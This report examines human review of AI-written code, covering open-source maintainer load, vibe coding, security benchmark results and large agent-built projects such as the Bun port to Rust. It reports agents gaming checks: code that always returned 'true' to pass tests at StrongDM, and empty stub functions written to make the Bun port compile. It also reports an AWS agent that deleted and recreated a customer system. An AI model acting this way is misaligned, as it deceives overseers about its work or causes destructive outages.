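Help Net Security reports that by April, Stenberg said slop reports had stopped and curl was getting more and more good ones, almost all written with AI help. Ending the payments may have driven away people who only wanted money, but AI tools also improved. The end of payments can't be the whole explanation, because Stenberg had already praised AI-assisted bug finding in October 2025, while the payments continued.

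Maintainers may also be reviewing more of what agents send them. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* reports that, in the public GitHub projects it studied, the share of merged agent pull requests that no person had reviewed fell from over half in mid-2025 to near the human rate of about 14% by early 2026. But in many cases the only reviewer was the developer who had prompted the agent, so the trend doesn't show that more independent reviewers were involved.

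### Whether to keep accepting outside contributions

The argument for openness is that a project can't know in advance which contributors will be useful. In the Linux Foundation's survey, 71% of maintainers agreed that AI makes it easier to start contributing. If curl had banned AI, it would also have lost the good security reports it now receives. Newcomers learn a project's customs through review, so a project that turns them away may have fewer maintainers later. According to *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, about 30% of surveyed contributors with unaccepted pull requests said the experience had discouraged them.

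The argument for restriction is that agents make contributions easy to produce without giving maintainers any more time to review them. In one study of popular projects, occasional contributors were almost half of all contributors but made only 1.7% of commits, so a project could turn many of them away and lose little code. Many projects also can't pay for more reviewers. Help Net Security's *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (2026) notes that the Apache Software Foundation, whose projects depend on volunteers, brought in about $2.4 million in 2024. Seven AI and technology companies and divisions, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have since offered $12.5 million for open-source security, according to heise's *AI Slop vs. Open Source*.

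Much depends on how cheaply maintainers can identify the bad contributions. Outside pull requests save them time only if

*qw* > *r*

where *q* is the share of pull requests that are useful, *w* is the time a useful one saves and *r* is the average time spent reviewing each one. If a useful pull request saves two hours and every review takes half an hour, at least a quarter must be useful for the maintainers to break even. With 20 useful ones in 100, they spend 50 hours on review to save 40.

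If a rule lets maintainers dismiss 60 of the 80 bad contributions in five minutes each, their review time falls to 25 hours and they are better off overall. Asking contributors to explain their changes could be such a rule, if maintainers can tell a contributor's own explanation from one an agent wrote. This calculation leaves out the value of training future maintainers, which favours openness, and the work of maintaining accepted code for years, which favours restriction.

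## Vibe coding, or accepting code without reading it

A contributor who can't explain a change may never have read the code. Some people deliberately build whole programs without reading the code and judge the results only by running them.

### Karpathy's post and the spread of the term

Karpathy coined the term "vibe coding" in a February 2025 post. He described dictating requests to Cursor, accepting every edit without reading the diff, and pasting error messages back without comment, which usually fixed the problem. When the model couldn't fix a bug, he worked around it or asked for random changes until it went away. He said the code grew beyond his usual comprehension and called the method "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects".

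*Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)* (Willison, 2025) defines vibe coding narrowly as building software with a language model without reviewing the code it writes. If a developer reads the code, tests it thoroughly and can explain it to someone else, Willison calls that software development, even if the model wrote every line.

Willison wrote this six weeks after Karpathy's post because people were already calling all AI-assisted programming vibe coding. The literature review *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (2026) lists posts on AI-assisted coding in general among its sources, as well as posts on vibe coding. This loose usage makes it hard to interpret figures on how common the practice is. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which 75% of respondents said they were vibe coding, but some of them may read everything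 their tools write. *From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) mentions an estimate that AI wrote almost all the code at about a quarter of recent startups backed by the investor Y Combinator, but the estimate doesn't show whether anyone read that code.

### What people do instead of reading

An earlier review by the same group, *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025), collected 518 first-hand accounts from 101 blogs, forums and similar sources. People with no background in software produced usable applications quickly, but many accounts described skipping tests, trusting the output uncritically or asking the AI tool to check its own work. Some people could not debug the programs they had built.

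These accounts come from people who chose to write about their experience. Sarkar and Drosos (2025), in *Vibe coding*, instead studied YouTube and Twitch videos of people working, but they warn that the creators were performing for an audience. Long pauses to read code make dull videos, so these recordings could understate how much people read in private.

Fawzy and colleagues surveyed 162 people who vibe code: 54 with no programming training, 54 novices and 54 professionals. The three groups had similar opinions of the quality of AI-written code, but only the group without training included people who never checked it before using it. About 45% of professionals said they always checked it. Less experienced people relied more on asking the tool again than on debugging by hand, and had more trouble understanding the code when something went wrong.

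Professionals who always read the code aren't vibe coding by Willison's definition. But "checking" code may not mean reading it, as in the surveys described earlier.

Asking an AI tool to fix an error can hide the problem. Suppose a woman with no programming experience uses one to build a booking page for her pottery classes. The page shows an error when a class is full, so she pastes the error into the tool, and it disappears. The tool may have fixed the booking logic, or it may have removed the check that produced the error, which would let people book a full class. The page appears to work either way, so she might not discover the overbooking until 14 people arrive for a class with 12 places.

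### Experienced developers and their agents

In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) studied developers with at least three years' professional experience. Between August and October 2025, they watched 13 developers each spend 45 minutes using agents on tasks of their own choosing, then interviewed them. They also surveyed 99 others.

Nine of the 13 developers, all working in areas they knew well, carefully reviewed every change the agent made. Developers also gave agents small pieces of work, with a median of 1.8 steps per prompt. Two had plans of about 70 steps but never let the agent carry out more than six at a time.

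Three others were working on unfamiliar tasks and didn't necessarily review the code. They watched what the program did, and two of them refused to let the agent install certain packages. The last developer wrote his own code and used the agent to explain the project to him.

The title is therefore too strong. These developers all kept some control over their agents, but whether they read the code depended on how well they knew the subject. That fits the pattern in Fawzy's survey, and it means that people read the code least when they know little about the subject. The developers also knew that researchers were watching, which may have made them more careful. Only 6% of those invited to the survey replied, and Huang and colleagues had deliberately approached GitHub users interested in AI tools.

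Habits may also have changed since 2025. In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like*, Willison (May 2026) says he no longer reviews every line his agents write, even for production. He compares this to working at a large company, where he would use another team's image-resizing service without reading its code unless something went wrong.

Willison sees a weakness in this comparison, because an agent, unlike a team, has no reputation to protect and can't be held to account. He also worries that each time unread code turns out fine, he becomes more likely to trust the agent at the wrong moment. Another difference is that someone on the other team has presumably read the code for their service.

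Some organisations have set rules on whether humans review code. Newman and colleagues quote an instruction at the software company StrongDM that forbids human review. Guidelines from Debian, an open-source operating system, and OWASP, a software security group, require human review of every pull request.

### Code that works but isn't secure

Zhao and colleagues built a benchmark, SusVibes, to test what happens when people accept code because it works. They searched open-source Python projects for changes that had fixed a security hole, went back to the version just before each fix, and removed the feature that contained the hole. An agent then has to write the feature again from a description of what it should do. One set of tests checks whether the feature works, and another checks whether the hole is back. The benchmark has 186 tasks, and the reference solutions average 175 lines.

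SWE-agent running Claude Sonnet 4 produced the most working solutions, with code that worked on 57.0% of tasks. Its code was also secure on only 11.8% of tasks, so about four in five of its working solutions had a security hole. In one, a password-checking function for the web framework Django returned faster in some cases than in others, which an attacker could use to find out which usernames existed.

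Zhao and colleagues conclude that users who accept any code that passes the functional tests will let in a vulnerability around 80% of the time. That figure applies only to features like those in the benchmark, all of which human programmers once implemented insecurely. The original human versions would therefore score 100% on functionality and 0% on security, so the benchmark can't show that agents write less secure code than people do.

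Asking for secure code helped only a little. When the researchers told SWE-agent which kind of weakness to avoid, in addition to the general security reminder the agents already had, the share of secure solutions rose from 11.8% to 15.1%, while the share that worked fell slightly. A user who doesn't read code is unlikely to know which weakness to name.

Newer models do much better. Endor Labs, a company that sells code-security tools, runs an extended version of the benchmark. The table combines results from Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* and Haynes (2026), *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*. The last column is the difference between the other two.

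| Agent and model | Works | Works and is secure | Works but has the hole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4 | 45.3% | 6.1% | 39.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 10.6% | 67.6% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 41.3% |
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 49.8% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 62.6% | 22.4% | 40.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.6% | 20.1% | 47.5% |
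| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 48.0% |

With Claude Code, the share of secure solutions rose about sixfold from Sonnet 4 to Fable 5.1. But far more features now work, which gives users less reason to reject them. Someone who keeps every working feature would end up with about 50 insecure features per 100 tasks, up from 39.

The top three models are too close on security to rank. Each had one attempt at about 179 scored tasks, which leaves a margin of error of roughly seven percentage points. The order also depends on Endor Labs' rule of not counting solutions that a model recalled from training. *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) reports that Opus 5 would lead Fable 5.1 by 46.4% to 41.3% if those solutions counted. The stricter rule is a better guide to how models will perform on new private code.

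Haynes points out that 67 of Fable 5.1's 156 working solutions were secure, and that nobody can tell which without checking them all. He estimates that checking them would cost $7,800, assuming an engineer spends half an hour on each at $100 an hour, compared with $672 to run the model. The half hour is a guess, and his company sells an alternative to manual checking. Even at five minutes each, the review would cost about twice as much as running the model.

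### Why running a program doesn't reveal a missing access check

One task comes from Home Assistant, a program for controlling devices around the home, which lets users read its error log in a web browser. The original code published the log as a plain file at a fixed address, and the server didn't require a login for such files. Anyone on the same network could therefore read the log, which might contain sensitive data.

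Suppose the owner had vibe coded this feature. She would log in, open the log and see her errors, just as she would in a secure version. To find the flaw, she would have to log out and request the log's address directly, but nothing on the screen would give her a reason to do that.

Someone who read the code could notice that this page skips the login check other pages use. Compagna reports that Fable 5.1 was the only model in Endor Labs' tests to write this feature securely without relying on a known fix. Fable 5.1 identified the problem while reading the project's file-serving code, before making its first edit. An automated test could also catch the missing check, but only if someone thought to request the log without logging in.

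### Failures in real use

It is harder to show that unread code caused a particular failure. Vibe Security Radar, a public tracker, traces published vulnerabilities to the commits that introduced them and checks those commits for signs of an AI tool. *VibeGuard* (2026) attributes the tracker to Georgia Tech and reports that it had listed 74 vulnerabilities by March 20, 2026. These cases are evidence that people published vulnerable code written by AI tools, but a commit doesn't record whether anyone read the code, so a lack of review is only an inference. The tracker would also miss AI-written code without such signs.

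The best-known incidents happened at Amazon, and neither is a clear case of unread code. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon's own AI coding tools had caused at least two outages at its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS). In one, a 13-hour outage in December, an agent had reportedly decided to delete and recreate a system that customers used (The Decoder, 2026). The engineers involved in both outages hadn't needed a second person's approval, which AWS normally requires.

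In a rebuttal that GeekWire called unusually pointed, AWS blamed user error in the form of misconfigured access controls and said the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence. It also said it had since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. That suggests AWS thought a second person could help prevent a repeat, but it doesn't establish that the lack of one caused the outage. The reported fault was an action the agent took, so reading agent-written code might not have prevented it.

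A month later, the Financial Times reported on outages at Amazon's online shop. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) quotes a briefing note that described a "trend of incidents" and listed AI-assisted changes among the factors. Fortune (2026) adds that, according to the Financial Times, the mention of AI-assisted changes was deleted before the meeting the note was written for.

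Amazon replied that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool took from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems had let the error spread further than it should have. The company also denied introducing new approval rules for engineers who use AI tools.

The two accounts don't fully contradict each other. Amazon's statement covers outages from a single week, while the note described a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025. "AI-assisted changes" is also a broader term than "AI-written code". If Amazon's account is right, the engineer failed to check advice rather than code. Without the internal reports on the earlier incidents, outsiders can't tell whether any of them involved code that nobody had read.

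### Where failure is cheap

Willison has published more than 80 vibe-coded experiments and recommends the practice for personal tools, where a bug hurts only the person who made them. He says it lets people without programming skills automate tedious tasks and helps experienced developers learn what the models can do. He calls vibe coding "grossly irresponsible" for software that handles other people's information.

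Prototypes are another good use of vibe coding, since they mainly have to show whether an idea is worth building. In Huang's survey, all 12 respondents who mentioned prototypes or small projects considered agents suitable for them. One said that a prototype of about 2,000 lines could be vibe coded efficiently.

Even a small vibe-coded project can run up a large bill. Willison mentions people who were charged thousands of dollars because their program used a paid service with no spending limit. He suggests that beginners start in a sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can do. Anthropic's Claude Artifacts, for example, blocked network requests when he wrote about it in 2025. Blocking them prevents many accidents but also rules out many useful programs.

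Whether code is worth reading depends on what it is used for, and that can change after someone has decided not to read it. Suppose a man vibe codes a script that renames his photos. Reading it would take 30 minutes, and there is a one-in-five chance that it contains a fault that would waste an hour of his time. He would lose an average of 12 minutes by not reading it, so he is right to skip it. If his employer then uses the same script, unchanged, on customers' files, the fault might waste 40 hours. The average loss would then be eight hours, compared with the 30 minutes needed to read the script.

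Reading the code may also take longer by then, because vibe-coded programs tend to grow without anyone keeping track of how they work. Willison advises people to ask someone more experienced to look at a vibe-coded program before others use it. That person has to review the whole program at once, and its author may not be able to answer questions about it.

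## How very large agent-written changes were checked

An experienced developer can read a small vibe-coded program before other people use it, but nobody can quickly read a million lines. In 2026, several engineers described projects in which agents wrote code faster than the people in charge could read it. They all needed another way to check whether the code worked.

### A million lines in 11 days

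Bun is a toolkit for running and building JavaScript programs, with more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a programming language in which developers manage memory themselves, and memory mistakes caused many of Bun's crashes. Rust, another language, automates much of that work, and its compiler rejects many of these mistakes before the program can run. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how he used agents to translate 535,496 lines of Bun's Zig code, not counting comments, into Rust in 11 days in May 2026.

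Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025. Sumner works for Anthropic and used a pre-release version of its Claude Fable 5 model for much of the port. He discloses this, but he is reporting on the success of tools his employer sells.

Sumner supervised about 50 workflows. In a typical one, an agent wrote or fixed code, two others looked for faults in it, and a fourth applied the corrections. Up to about 64 agents worked at once. The finished change added 1,009,272 lines and would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's listed prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to do the same work by hand.

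Sumner could not have read all the added lines in 11 days. Even without sleeping, he would have had to read 64 lines a minute. At 200 lines an hour, one person would need about 5,046 hours to read them once, or nearly two and a half years of 40-hour weeks, which is most of the three engineer-years he thinks the agents saved. At 750 lines an hour, the pace at which inspectors in 1991 found errors in only 0.8% of lines, it would still take about 34 weeks.

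### Why a port is easier to check

With a new feature, reviewers first have to work out what the code should do. A port only has to do what the old program did, and anyone who doubts a result can run the old version on the same input.

Bun also had a large test suite before the agents started, so the agents couldn't build the same misunderstanding into the code and all of its tests. The tests are written in TypeScript and don't depend on the language Bun is written in, so they could check both versions. On one Linux system, they made about 1.39 million individual checks. Sumner merged the port after the whole suite passed on all six platforms that Bun's automated checks covered. He says the team didn't skip or delete any tests, and he confirmed that the tests were actually running.

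He also had the agents keep the old design and translate the code file by file, so developers who understood the Zig version could still find their way around the new code. This avoids some of the trouble with code that nobody on the team wrote.

### AI reviewers and partial reading

The reviewing agents saw a change without its author's reasoning, and Sumner told them to assume the change was wrong. In one case, a reviewing agent caught a memory error in new code that compiled and looked plausible. The code called a library to close a connection, which the library would do a moment later, but Rust would have freed the connection's memory immediately. The library would then have used the freed memory and freed it again.

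When agents kept making the same kind of mistake, Sumner changed their instructions instead of fixing the code himself. For example, after he asked them to make everything compile, some replaced difficult functions with empty ones. He then told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it.

Sumner checked whether the reviewing agents were catching real differences from the Zig code, and he compared a lot of the code with the original himself. He doesn't say how much he read or how he chose it. That matters because a reader can draw conclusions about the unread files only from a representative sample. If someone reads *n* files chosen at random and finds no serious fault, the share of files with one is probably below

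3/*n*

at the usual 95% confidence level. The port covered 1,448 files, which works out at about 700 added lines each. Reading 30 of them would take about 105 hours at 200 lines an hour, and up to a tenth of the files could still be faulty. Lowering that limit to 1% would mean reading 300 files, or more than 1,000 hours of work. Even then, the calculation assumes that the reader recognises every fault.

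### What the checks missed

By July 8, less than eight weeks after the merge, the team had fixed all 19 known regressions from the port. Two of them show what reading the code can and can't catch.

Bun stores long filenames in blocks of memory. An agent had set the size of some of these blocks to 64 instead of 2,048, and noted in a comment that the number was a placeholder. This cut the maximum number of filenames from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. A person who read the source file might well have noticed the comment.

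The other fault was harder to see. One line of the Zig code both performed an action and checked the result, and the Rust version looked almost the same. But Rust removes that kind of check from released software, which removed the action too, so some web pages stopped updating properly when developers edited them. A reviewer who didn't know this about Rust could easily have approved the line after comparing the two versions.

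Nineteen faults is a small number for a change of this size, but it includes only those that somebody noticed. Sumner also reports that the new version fixes 128 bugs from the last Zig release, although some of those fixes came after the port. In one test, after building the same project 2,000 times, the old version used 6,745 MB of memory and the new one used 609 MB.

Other people could test some of this, because Claude Code has used the Rust version since June 17 and many developers were therefore running it within weeks of the merge. Willison (2026) confirmed that his copy of Claude Code contained it, but noted on July 19 that Bun had not yet published it as a regular release, so users who waited for that release couldn't have reported problems by then. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* adds little independent evidence about the quality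 of the code because it follows Sumner's account closely, though it mentions about 1,600 compiler errors where he gives 16,000.

### Three projects with less to check against

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes an Anthropic project in which 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into software a computer can run. In *Harness engineering*, Lopopolo (2026) reports on an OpenAI team that built an internal product without writing any code by hand. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, McCarthy (2026) describes his team at StrongDM, which sells software for controlling access to company systems. The team has a rule that people must not review code.

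| | Bun | C compiler | OpenAI's product | StrongDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 1,009,272 lines added | 100,000 lines | About 1 million lines | 32,200 lines in one released program |
| Time | 11 days | Two weeks | Five months | Not stated |
| People | One engineer | One researcher | Three engineers, later seven | Three |
| Hours to read at 200 lines an hour (arithmetic) | 5,046 | 500 | About 5,000 | 161 |
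| Main outside reference | Old program and its tests | An established compiler and test suites | None | The services its software connects to |

Carlini's agents wrote a compiler from scratch, but they could compare their work with GCC, a widely used compiler. When they tried to compile Linux, they all got stuck on the same bug. Carlini therefore had GCC compile most of the files and the new compiler compile the rest. If Linux ran, the new compiler had handled its share correctly, and if it didn't, the agents could narrow down which files the new compiler had gotten wrong.

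This method tests what the compiled programs do, but not how well the agents designed the compiler. The compiler passed 99% of most test suites, yet it produced less efficient programs than GCC does with all optimisations off. It still relied on GCC for one step in starting Linux on ordinary PCs. Late in the project, new features often broke old ones, and Carlini couldn't fully fix this. According to Willison (2026), the compiler expert Chris Lattner reviewed the code and was generally impressed. Carlini warns that passing tests can make a project look finished when it usually isn't.

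OpenAI's team had no earlier version to compare with. Agents reviewed one another's changes, and automated rules enforced the structure of the code. Agents could also operate the product, reproduce a bug, and record videos before and after fixing it. ZenML's *Zero Human-Written Code* says people did not review the code, but Lopopolo says only that they weren't required to.

The agents copied poor code that was already in the project, and the team used to spend every Friday cleaning it up. Other agents now do most of the cleanup, and a person can review most of their corrections in under a minute. Lopopolo also writes that as agents produced more, people's capacity to test the product became the bottleneck. People still needed to check the work even though review was optional. He gives no defect counts and says nobody yet knows how well the design will hold up over several years.

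Lopopolo argues that when agents produce far more than people can attend to, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". That is reasonable for a trial product with a few hundred internal users, but less reasonable for software that issues refunds.

### StrongDM's replacement for review

At StrongDM, some agents passed narrow tests by writing code that always returned "true". In response, McCarthy's team wrote scenarios of how customers would use the software and often kept them outside the codebase, where the agents couldn't adjust them to fit the code. An AI model estimates what fraction of the test runs would satisfy a user.

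The runs use imitations of services such as Slack and Okta, a login service, so the team can try thousands of scenarios an hour without disturbing the real services. *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software without even looking* (Willison, 2026) reports that agents built these imitations from public documentation. To keep the imitations accurate, the team required them to work with software libraries designed for the real services. This checks them against code from outside the team, but only for the behaviour those libraries use.

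An average satisfaction score can hide a rare but serious failure. Suppose 199 out of 200 runs go well, but in the other a former employee keeps access to the company's files. The software scores 99.5%, but no security team would accept it. An AI judge may also have the same blind spots as the agent that wrote the code, according to Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026).

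McCarthy doesn't publish defect figures, so outsiders can't tell how often either problem occurs. One person could read the released program in about a month, so size alone doesn't explain his rule.

### Whether a person should review every change

Those who want to end compulsory human review argue that people should instead specify what software must do, design the tests and monitor the results. Their best evidence is the Bun port, which went into wide use and had few known faults. Evidence from ordinary review also supports them, since reviewers mostly comment on things other than defects, and people who approve requests all day can stop reading them.

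According to Newman and colleagues, the OWASP and Debian guidelines that require human review give security and the need for human responsibility as reasons. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* warns that many developers let agents act with the developer's full permissions and little oversight. Defra, the British government's environment department, calls human review of AI-generated code essential and requires a second reviewer for security-critical parts.

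Supporters of compulsory review can point to working code that lacked access checks, and to the patches that maintainers rejected even though they passed their tests. These are good reasons not to rely on ordinary tests alone. They are weaker evidence for compulsory review, because a rule can't ensure that the person approving the code reads it carefully. Under such a rule, Bun's reviewers would have had to spend years reading the code or approve it without reading it carefully. To work as intended, the rule would also have to limit how much code agents submit.

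The argument from responsibility doesn't depend on how many faults reviewers find. Stanford Law School asks whether the engineers, the AI provider or the seller should be liable if an access system fails because of an error that nobody saw. A company could settle that by naming a responsible person, but that person would have trouble explaining a failure in code they had never read. Nicholson (2025), in *How OpenAI Engineers use Codex to Tackle Big Projects with Rigor*, describes an event about keeping people "fully accountable for every line that ships". Two months later, Lopopolo described a team at the same company that could ship code without reading it.

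A commentary on OpenAI's project, also titled *Harness Engineering*, takes a middle position and argues that automated checks should direct human attention to where it matters most, not necessarily eliminate it. Sumner's port fits that description better than StrongDM's rule does. Reading less of the code is easiest to justify when an older program shows the correct behavior and failures are easy to notice, but new security software usually has neither advantage.

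### Why the published successes are a selected sample

devtake's *Jarred Sumner rewrote 960,000 lines of Bun from Zig to Rust* reports that on May 9, five days before the merge, Sumner said there was a "very high chance" that he would throw all the code away. If he had, he would have had less reason to write a detailed account two months later. Carlini's account of his successful compiler project includes only a few lines about his attempts at the same project with earlier models. The first ones barely produced a working compiler, and Claude Opus 4.5 produced one that couldn't compile any large real project.

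Suppose 100 teams try something similar and 20 succeed. If half of the successful teams publish an account but only one in 20 of the unsuccessful teams does, readers will see ten successes and four failures. The success rate will look like 71% when it is really 20%.

The people who reported these projects also have more money and expertise than most teams. Three of the four projects took place at companies that sell AI models, and McCarthy suggests spending at least $1,000 per engineer per day on AI. Their methods may not work as well for a team with a smaller budget and a poor test suite.

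Selective reporting can also make unreviewed code look worse than it is, because newspapers cover a 13-hour outage but not an unreviewed program that runs for a year without trouble.
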